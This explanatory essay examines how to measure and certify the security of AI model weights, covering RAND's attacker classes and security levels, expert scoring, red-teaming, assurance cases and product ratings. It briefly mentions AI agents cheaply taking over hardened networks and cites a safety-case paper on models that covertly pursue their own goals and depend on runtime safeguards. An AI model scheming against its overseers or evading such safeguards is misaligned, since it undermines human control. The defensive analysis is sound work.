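Surveys capture many incidents that never become public. The Sarbanes-Oxley study cites industry estimates that only 3% to 30% of breaches are made public. Firms have less reason to hide a breach in a confidential survey, but they cannot report breaches they have not detected.

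The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the Israeli group, 46% of firms had handled an attack within a year, while public records show a breach at about 2% of American hospitals in an average year. The Israeli survey counted failed attempts, whereas the hospital records covered only publicly announced breaches, so the 23-fold gap overstates any difference in security. Comparisons within one survey are safer if well-defended and poorly defended firms understand the question the same way.

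Most respondents to security surveys do not report what their incidents cost. *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) used telephone interviews with 5,000 German firms, of which 2,004 described their most severe incident from the previous year. Only 996 gave a cost, and missing answers to other questions reduced the main analysis to 493. All 493 had suffered an incident, so the analysis can examine what made incidents expensive but not what prevented them. The survey also had no adequate measure of the threat each firm faced, so the researchers had to assume that a firm's size and other characteristics reflected it.

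### Woods and Böhme's verdict

The German study took its framework from Woods and Böhme's 2021 review, in which threats cause harm, exposure amplifies it and security reduces it. According to von Skarczinski and colleagues, very few researchers had linked security measures directly to harm while accounting for confounding factors or firm characteristics.

Woods and Böhme asked which interventions reduce harm. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* quotes their conclusion that the answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". They also found that security matters once studies account for threat and exposure. The two findings are compatible because a study can show that well-defended organisations do better without showing which defences are responsible. The Israeli study has the same limit, since Gandal and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about any single control.

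Woods and Böhme also relied on academic studies, which mostly had to use the few incidents that become public. Woods and Seymour could later rank controls partly because they added industry reports based on private claims records. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) found that policymakers still could not compare interventions to see which did most to improve security and reduce harm.

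A government could get a better answer by offering security help to firms chosen at random instead of relying on the Israeli directive. If the help lowered the share of firms handling an attack from 46% to 40%, a trial would need about 1,100 firms in each group to detect the difference reliably. The total of about 2,200 is only slightly more than the 2,020 firms that answered the Israeli survey.

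## Security levels defined for model weights

Even a randomised trial with 2,200 ordinary firms would reveal little about how well one AI developer could protect its model weights from a state. RAND (2024) instead started with the attacker, defining five classes of attack that range from amateur attempts to operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. It also defined five security levels, each of which should withstand the class of attack with the same number.

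### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study:

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Already in place | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
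| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
| OC3, insider | An employee with far less skill and money | Not stated | Not stated | Access to sensitive company resources | Disgruntled staff |
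| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

State resources include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The budgets cover only the operation itself, so the scheme accounts for RAND's point that each additional operation costs a state little.

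The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. A skilled criminal group's untargeted attacks count as OC2, and a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few at OC5. To choose a level, a developer therefore has to identify its likely attackers and judge how badly each one wants its weights, which is part of the developer's exposure.

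Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a senior researcher with no budget may have access that ten outside professionals would need months to obtain. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, are cautiously worded. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions (OC4), while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Neither definition specifies a success rate or a time period. If "most" means 90%, a developer at SL4 would have about a 35% chance of thwarting all of ten independent OC4 attempts by a state.

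### From attack methods to controls

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, six came from national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

With the experts' help, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to attack model weights. Some are routine, such as exploiting a flaw the victim has not patched. Others involve bribery, eavesdropping or military takeover. There was public evidence that most had been used. The list also includes methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

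The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is meant to reflect the chance that an attacker could and would carry out the attack in a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score doesn't mean the attacker would obtain them.

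RAND describes each published score as a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments that couldn't be averaged. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. In later rounds, experts saw tentative scores, and RAND encouraged them to focus on any they thought were wrong. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can make silence look like agreement, and people who see a number first tend to stay close to it.

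The researchers also disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done. Such corrections can only raise a score, because no incident record can prove that an attack is impossible.

Under the guiding rule, a control against a particular attack belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. For example, if an attack scores 1 for attacker classes OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the control first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

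Under this rule, the difference between a 1 and a 2 matters most. Suppose three of five experts give an attack by OC3 a score of 1 and two give it a 2. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1, so the control can wait until SL4. If one expert changes a 1 to a 2, the average becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2, and every developer aiming for SL3 needs the control.

RAND adjusted the lists in further consultations, partly to add redundancy. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It could not have derived these numbers from the feasibility scores, because the scores describe attacks on a lightly defended company. They help to show which attacks need a defence, but not whether the chosen defences would work.

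### A level and its benchmark

A system reaches a security level when it can withstand a given class of attacker. RAND pairs each level with a benchmark, a list of the controls it estimates are the minimum needed to reach that level. Each benchmark includes all the controls in the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the controls its benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
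| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on outbound data, isolated storage, attempts by the developer to steal its own weights |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical verification of key hardware |

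Some of the benchmarks include maturity ratings. SL1 to SL4 require successive stages of CISA's maturity model for "zero trust", the practice of checking every access request wherever it comes from. A developer that claims to meet the SL4 benchmark therefore relies partly on a maturity assessment, which has the usual scoring difficulties.

A developer can meet the benchmark for a security level without reaching that level. For example, if an engineer has left a second, poorly protected copy of the weights on another server, a thief can take that copy and avoid the other controls. A developer might also reach the level using controls that aren't on the list. RAND therefore says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

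The benchmarks also go out of date, because RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024. The Zero Energy tests showed that two years later, an AI agent without safeguards could take over a hardened network for as little as $50. An amateur with such an agent could pay for 20 runs at that price within OC1's $1,000 budget. Somebody therefore needs to repeat the scoring. If that operation still counts as OC1, the 2024 controls may no longer be enough for SL1, but if its capability puts it in a higher class, the budgets no longer describe the classes.

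RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5, the highest level, was "currently not possible". It had left out measures that would need new research, but several of the remaining ones did not yet exist as usable products. A developer would probably also need help from national security agencies.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical intrusion, human spying and supply chains. They varied especially on two capabilities associated with states, a ready supply of zero-days and side-channel attacks. In a side-channel attack, a spy works out secrets from signals that equipment gives off, such as radio emissions or the timing of its operations.

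The same pattern appeared when the experts discussed defences. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but argued over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A compromise between those positions may represent nobody's view, just as an average score of 3 would if five experts scored an attack 1 and five scored it 5.

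Several disputes were about controls that slow down research. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also debated limits on outbound data. Supporters thought a limit could prevent theft without much inconvenience, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use. Calculating how long it would take to copy the weights out under a given limit could settle part of that argument.

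The experts agreed more about which controls to include than about which ones improve security the most. Researchers who study ordinary breaches also have difficulty telling which controls matter most. But support was strong for treating insiders as a major risk, building good basic infrastructure, and developing confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is using it.

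RAND warns that its scores may understate the threat. National security experts told the researchers that the public never learned of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about. States have also used new techniques for years before anyone else discovered them.

The secrecy of some cases is a good reason to ask experts instead of relying on incident records, but it also makes the experts' answers hard for readers to check. Only six of the 32 interviewees came from national security agencies. Some of the others may have had similar experience, but the group's opinion on OC5 probably depends on what a few people know.

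### Work since 2024

Two later projects build on the scheme. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, produced the draft SL5 standard after workshops and research with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in ten families in the March 2026 version, updated that June. They adapt a US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres, aiming to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

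The 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead. A developer could adopt them all and still lack protections it needs for SL5. The standard turns a broad benchmark into more specific requirements, but its choice of controls comes mainly from expert judgement. Nobody has yet shown that a site built to the standard would stop an OC5 operation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme in July 2026 from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They kept the five classes of attacker, expanded the list of attacks to 44 and defined five new levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer might want SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

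The researchers drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while ten contributed separately. The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could counter it, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The scores therefore mainly measure agreement among the experts. An attack that all 20 thought was just about feasible would score higher than one that 12 considered easy and eight impossible.

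The study improved on the 2024 method in one respect, by calculating "gap scores" that compare the experts' views of what attackers could do with their views of how well the defences would work. The researchers used these scores, which are still based entirely on opinion, to adjust levels that seemed too weak or too strong.

Those opinions also varied with experts' backgrounds. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned whether soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures were worth the cost, while most of the experts from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. A panel with more intelligence officers might therefore have written a stricter benchmark.

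### Where developers stand

Public statements about developers' current levels are claims and estimates, not test results. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, presented this as a personal estimate because developers do not publish their levels.

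Anthropic's own claim that month covered mainly non-state attackers. In August 2026 it published a less favourable assessment of itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several new zero-days, from the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no other leading developer met the standard either. This is also a developer's claim, but it is easier to believe because it admits a weakness.

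On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". These are outside estimates, and Faisal reports that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

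The objection matters because an outsider can't easily check how many copies of the weights exist or who can approve access to them, so the estimate could be too high or too low. But the estimate fits what Anthropic said in August. SL3 should withstand insiders, and RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" include such a person, Anthropic is below SL3 by its own account.

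Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems is the closest thing to a test result, but it never reached the model weights, so it does not establish a security level for them.

### The case for a shared scale

Like Australia's Essential Eight, RAND's scheme ties its levels to attackers, but it also specifies each attacker's team, budget and time limit. A claim of SL3 is therefore more specific than a claim of Tier 3 in NIST's framework. But nobody has shown that developers at higher levels suffer fewer thefts. There are few developers to compare, and RAND could name only one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked.

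RAND argues for using the levels anyway because outsiders have an interest in how well a developer protects a model that thieves could use to harm the public. NIST lets each organisation set its own requirements, which is reasonable when the organisation bears most of the loss from a security failure. Without a common scale, though, two developers could both promise "strong security" and mean protection from very different attackers.

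RAND accepts that a developer may concentrate on a fixed list and neglect risks particular to its own systems. It presents the benchmarks as a starting point that security teams should adapt. RAND also publishes the individual scores, so critics can dispute its judgement about one attack without rejecting the whole scheme.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* shows how the vocabulary can be useful even if the benchmarks are imperfect. In it, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study, examined the security that developers had promised in 2025 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind planned to protect such models at SL2, which by definition does not cover attacks by crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo could not place OpenAI's plan on the scale because it did not commit the company to any specific security measures.

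## Whether any measurement could certify a protection level

RAND's security levels let a developer name the attackers it means to withstand. To certify a level, an outsider would have to confirm that the developer can withstand those attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that there is no agreed procedure for regulators to check an AI developer's security or for developers to demonstrate it. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market.

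### What a certificate would have to state

A useful certificate would name the attacker, the routes it covers, the chance of theft and the period. For example:

*If an OC4 operation targets this model's weights during 2027, by any route, the chance that it obtains a working copy is below 10%.*

Without "by any route", the certificate might cover hacking but leave out bribery. "A working copy" must include a compressed or damaged copy that a thief could repair. The 10% applies to a single operation, so the chance of theft over a longer period depends on how often attackers try. With three independent attempts a year, it could be as high as 27% after one year and 79% after five. A developer has little influence over the number of attempts, so an assessor can more reasonably certify the chance per operation than the chance per year.

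### Inferring security from a clean record

The simplest evidence would be a long period without a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, evidently not counting the one or two leaks that RAND named.

To see how much a clean record can show, suppose that attackers of a given class target a site every year and have the same independent chance *p* of stealing the weights each time. The chance of no thefts in *n* years is:

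*P(no thefts) = (1 − p)^n*

The highest theft rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

By the statistical rule of three, if no theft occurs in n site-years of attack (one site-year is one site under attack for one year), the yearly chance of theft is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An assessor therefore needs about 300 site-years without a theft to show that the chance is below 1%, which would take five developers with one site each 60 years. Five years of clean records from the same developers make 25 site-years and show only that the chance is below about 12%.

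That figure holds only if the developers would notice every theft. If they would notice only one in five, the record limits noticed thefts to 12% a year, and so all thefts to about 60%. If they would notice fewer than about one in nine, the record sets no limit, because even if thieves succeeded at every site every year, there would be a more than 5% chance that nobody noticed a theft in 25 site-years.

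Years without an OC5 attempt do not count either. Even a leading state can run only a few OC5 operations a year across all its targets. If only five of the 25 site-years included an attempt, the upper limit would be 45%, even with perfect detection.

The calculation also treats every site-year as a repeat of the same experiment. A developer that has replaced its network has no record for the new one, and an intelligence service that failed before may since have acquired a better AI agent. Developers may also share a cloud provider or chip supplier, so one flaw could expose all of them at once, and 25 site-years may then provide little more information than five.

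Staged attacks produce numbers faster. If an AI agent failed in all of 300 independent attempts on a developer's network, its chance of success per attempt would probably be below 1%, but that estimate would apply only to that agent and that version of the network. Gekker and colleagues write that companies can hire red teams to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers.

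They suggest making up the difference by giving the testers advantages a state might already have, such as an employee's login, the access a zero-day would provide, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. The test then shows whether an attacker with those advantages can reach the weights. This is a sensible way around the shortage of elite attackers, but the result depends on how much access the testers receive, since too much would make every site fail and too little would let a weak site pass. Gekker and colleagues also recommend red-teaming by governments, which can draw on intelligence about real attackers.

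### Scoring the effort of an attack

Product testers can assess security without waiting for thefts. Many governments recognise certificates issued under the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under the standard's evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), an evaluator looks for ways to attack the product, tests the plausible ones and scores each attack that works, giving more points to attacks that take more effort.

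The manual's worked example is a PIN of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567. A four-digit PIN has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, and removing 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking it. Finding the right PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

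The table scores this attack beside an invented one by a team like RAND's OC3, which has ten experienced professionals and several months:

| Factor | Possible points | Guessing the PIN | Specialist team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a week: 1 | Up to four months: 13 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (experts in several fields) | None: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
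| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (secrets known to a few people) | Public: 0 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (a month or more) | Unlimited: 0 | Under a month: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | 0 to 57 | 1 | 32 |

The manual calls access to the PIN terminal "easy", which would add a point under its own table. But its total is 1, so it must have counted access as unlimited.

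Attacks that total up to 9 points need only "Basic" attack potential. Those with 10 to 13 points need "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", and 20 to 24 "High". A product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works. To pass at the highest level, it has to resist every attack below 25 points, so one successful attack worth 21 points makes it fail.

The specialist team's 32 points are well above that limit. A product could therefore hold the highest rating and still be broken by a team from the third of RAND's five classes. Evaluators may not know about such attacks. FMV, a Swedish certification body, notes that they typically do not recognise vulnerabilities that require very high attack potential.

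A small change in an estimate can also change the verdict. Suppose an attack needs an expert (6 points), restricted documents (3), brief access (1) and specialised equipment (4). If the evaluator thinks it would take three weeks, the total is 18 and the product fails the second-highest level, but at five weeks the total is 21 and it passes. If an AI agent let an amateur carry out the same attack in a day, the total would fall to 8. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

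*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, covers tamper-resistant hardware and scores devising an attack separately from repeating it. Suppose experts in several fields need sensitive design information and more than a month to devise an attack, which a moderately skilled person can then repeat in a day. Leaving aside equipment and samples of the device, devising the attack scores 13 points and repeating it scores 3, which the published method adds for a total of 16. But an intelligence service that has already devised the attack only has to repeat it, so a certificate meant for states should report both numbers. The score is also partly negotiated, since the developer can challenge the evaluator's estimates, and the certifying body decides if they cannot agree.

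### Minutes of resistance

Safe makers publish a more direct measure. According to American Security Safes' *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*, the door of a safe rated TL-30 withstands 30 minutes of work with specified tools, including drills, power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The safe fails if testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer.

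The label also shows which attacks the test covered. In the testing company UL's list of classes (2009), testers attack only the door and front of a TL-30 safe, but the whole body of a TL-30X6. For a TXTL-60X6, they also use torches and explosives.

American rules for storing narcotics distinguish further between methods of attack. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* requires a safe to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. A man-minute is one person working for one minute, so two burglars would reach 10 man-minutes in five minutes. The forced-entry figure is the lowest, presumably because a noisy attack is the most likely to draw a response.

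### From a safe to a company

These ratings work because a safe is a bounded object. A laboratory can buy several identical safes and test them to destruction. A safe installed in a shop will still have the same walls in ten years, and its owner can protect the untested back by bolting the safe against concrete.

An AI developer cannot give testers a second copy of itself to break. People join and leave, suppliers send updates, and engineers change the software every day. If an evaluation takes three months and engineers make 20 changes each working day, the company will have changed in about 1,300 ways by the end. Most of these changes will not matter, but one may open a new route to the weights.

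Points for an attacker's effort also mean much less inside a company. The Common Criteria table gives up to 11 points for secret knowledge and up to 10 for difficult access, but an engineer who works on the weights already has both. The table has no row for the price of a bribe. Evaluators may dismiss an attack that needs two undetected weeks beside a machine if guards pass regularly, but the manual warns that this reasoning does not apply to a product attackers can reach over a network. It also warns that one flaw may make another easier to exploit, and attackers can combine far more flaws in a company than in a smart card.

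More frequent inspection would solve some of these problems. Gekker and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Inspectors based at an AI developer could check important changes as engineers made them. They would still need a way to judge whether the changed system could withstand an attack by a state.

### Assurance cases

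An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a stated goal under stated conditions. Its authors divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Engineers use such arguments for systems that they cannot test to destruction, such as railways and nuclear plants. The argument is most useful if its authors also say what finding would refute each claim. For model weights, part of one might look like this:

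| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is on the isolated network | An independent search of servers, backups and drives | A copy anywhere else |
| At most 2 gigabytes a day can leave that network | Measurements while testers overload every link | A higher reading or an unlisted link |
| No employee can remove a drive alone | Unannounced attempts by staff who are helping the assessor | One successful attempt |
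| The processors do not reveal the weights when someone opens or probes them | Laboratory attacks on sample processors | Weights recovered from a sample |
| The four claims above cover every route | Review by experienced attackers and intelligence officers | A route that avoids all four defences |

This format can combine measurements, tests and expert judgement without averaging them into a score. It also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the assessor would need to be about 99% confident in each claim.

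The last claim is the hardest to support, because reviewers can only look for routes they can imagine. Even a mathematical proof can leave one out. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) describes how researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, the Spectre flaw in processors violated that property. The proof covered information that passes through storage, so it did not rule out side-channel attacks such as Spectre.

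Some AI researchers have started to write safety cases, which are assurance cases about the dangers of a system. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concerns models that might covertly pursue their own goals. One of its arguments relies on safeguards that the developer applies whenever the model runs. A thief could run stolen weights without those safeguards, so the paper assumes that the weights are secure and refers readers to RAND for how to secure them. A developer's careful case about its model's behaviour could therefore depend on a much less careful claim that the weights are secure.

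The draft SL5 standard contains some parts of an assurance case for weight security. Thiergart and colleagues state the assumption behind their hardware limit on outbound data, which is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If a developer finds that this assumption is false, it has to use other controls. The draft also repeats NIST's requirement to test whether data can get out. But the draft sets requirements for any site, while an assurance case would have to show that a particular site meets them and that meeting them is enough to secure the weights.

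### Which security claims evidence can refute

The security researcher Cormac Herley has questioned whether evidence can support security claims at all. His paper *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the point that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation proves it is secure, because a later attack may succeed.

Nobody can refute a claim that a control is *necessary*. To disprove "passwords under seven characters are insecure", someone would have to show that a shorter password is secure, and no amount of trouble-free use can show this. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't prove it would be safe the next year. A list of controls can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no evidence can justify shortening it. By contrast, a single successful attack refutes a claim that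 a set of controls is *sufficient*.

RAND presents the controls in each benchmark as both enough for that level and the minimum for it. An OC3 theft from a site that met the SL3 benchmark would count against the claim that those controls are enough. But by Herley's argument, no observation could show that a site needs fewer. If a site with seven independent layers of security went ten years without a theft, a defender of RAND's eight layers could say that no attacker able to defeat seven had tried yet.

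One reply is to limit the claim. "This network is secure" has no end date, but "no more than 2 gigabytes will leave this network on any day in 2027" is false as soon as a meter records 3 gigabytes leaving in one day that year. Herley allows for this, since he exempts predictions with a stated time limit and says that claims become testable when the people making them specify the conditions. He objects to conditions as vague as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that an attacker met them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do, with each successful attack showing what the next version of the claim has to cover.

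This works less well for theft than for a rate limit. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, but a developer may never learn that someone copied its weights. A claim with a probability is also harder to refute, since one theft would not disprove a 10% chance of theft. Even a refutable claim gains little support from passing a test that was unlikely to refute it even if it were false. If a red team had only a one in five chance of finding a serious flaw, a clean report is weak evidence that there is none.

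### A narrower certificate

A certificate could cover a part of the defences that testers can isolate, measure and attack repeatedly. The maximum outbound data rate is the best candidate, because an assessor can inspect the device that enforces it, try to send data out faster and trace every cable that leaves the enclosure.

The certificate should state the rate, not the time a theft would take. The rate depends on the device, but the time also depends on the model's size and how far a thief can compress it. Better compression would therefore make a certified time wrong even if nothing at the site changed. The developer could recalculate the time whenever new research appeared. The certificate would not cover stolen drives.

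Another option is to certify the hardware that holds the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and run it without ever releasing the weights. Ordinary AI servers depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one may expose the model. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request. Because it would be a device, like a safe, rather than a whole company, laboratories could buy samples and try to break them. Mathematicians would also have a better chance of proving that its design does not leak.

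Nobody has yet built the complete device, which Gekker and colleagues think is probably several years away. They cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years. Testers would also need a harder test, because the current American standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, and the Common Criteria scale has no grades above 25 points.

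Sampling protects less well against a state than against a burglar. If a state secretly altered one module in 1,000 at the factory, an assessor who took apart 60 at random would have only a 6% chance of finding an altered one. New internal software could also make the tested version obsolete, but a module that nobody can update would keep its flaws.

Even a perfect module would leave some thefts possible. Customers could use a model's answers to train an imitation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem for many uses. The design they describe also runs only finished models, so developers would still have to train the model on other machines, where a thief could copy the weights before they reached the module.

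A narrow certificate would still be useful despite these limits. A tested rate limit would constrain every theft over the network, and a tested module would protect copies in data centres that the developer does not own. But customers or regulators could mistake a certificate for one component for a certificate for the whole company. A buyer can tell from the label TL-30 that nobody tested the back of the safe, and a certificate for a weight module should state just as plainly that it does not cover the copy on the training servers.
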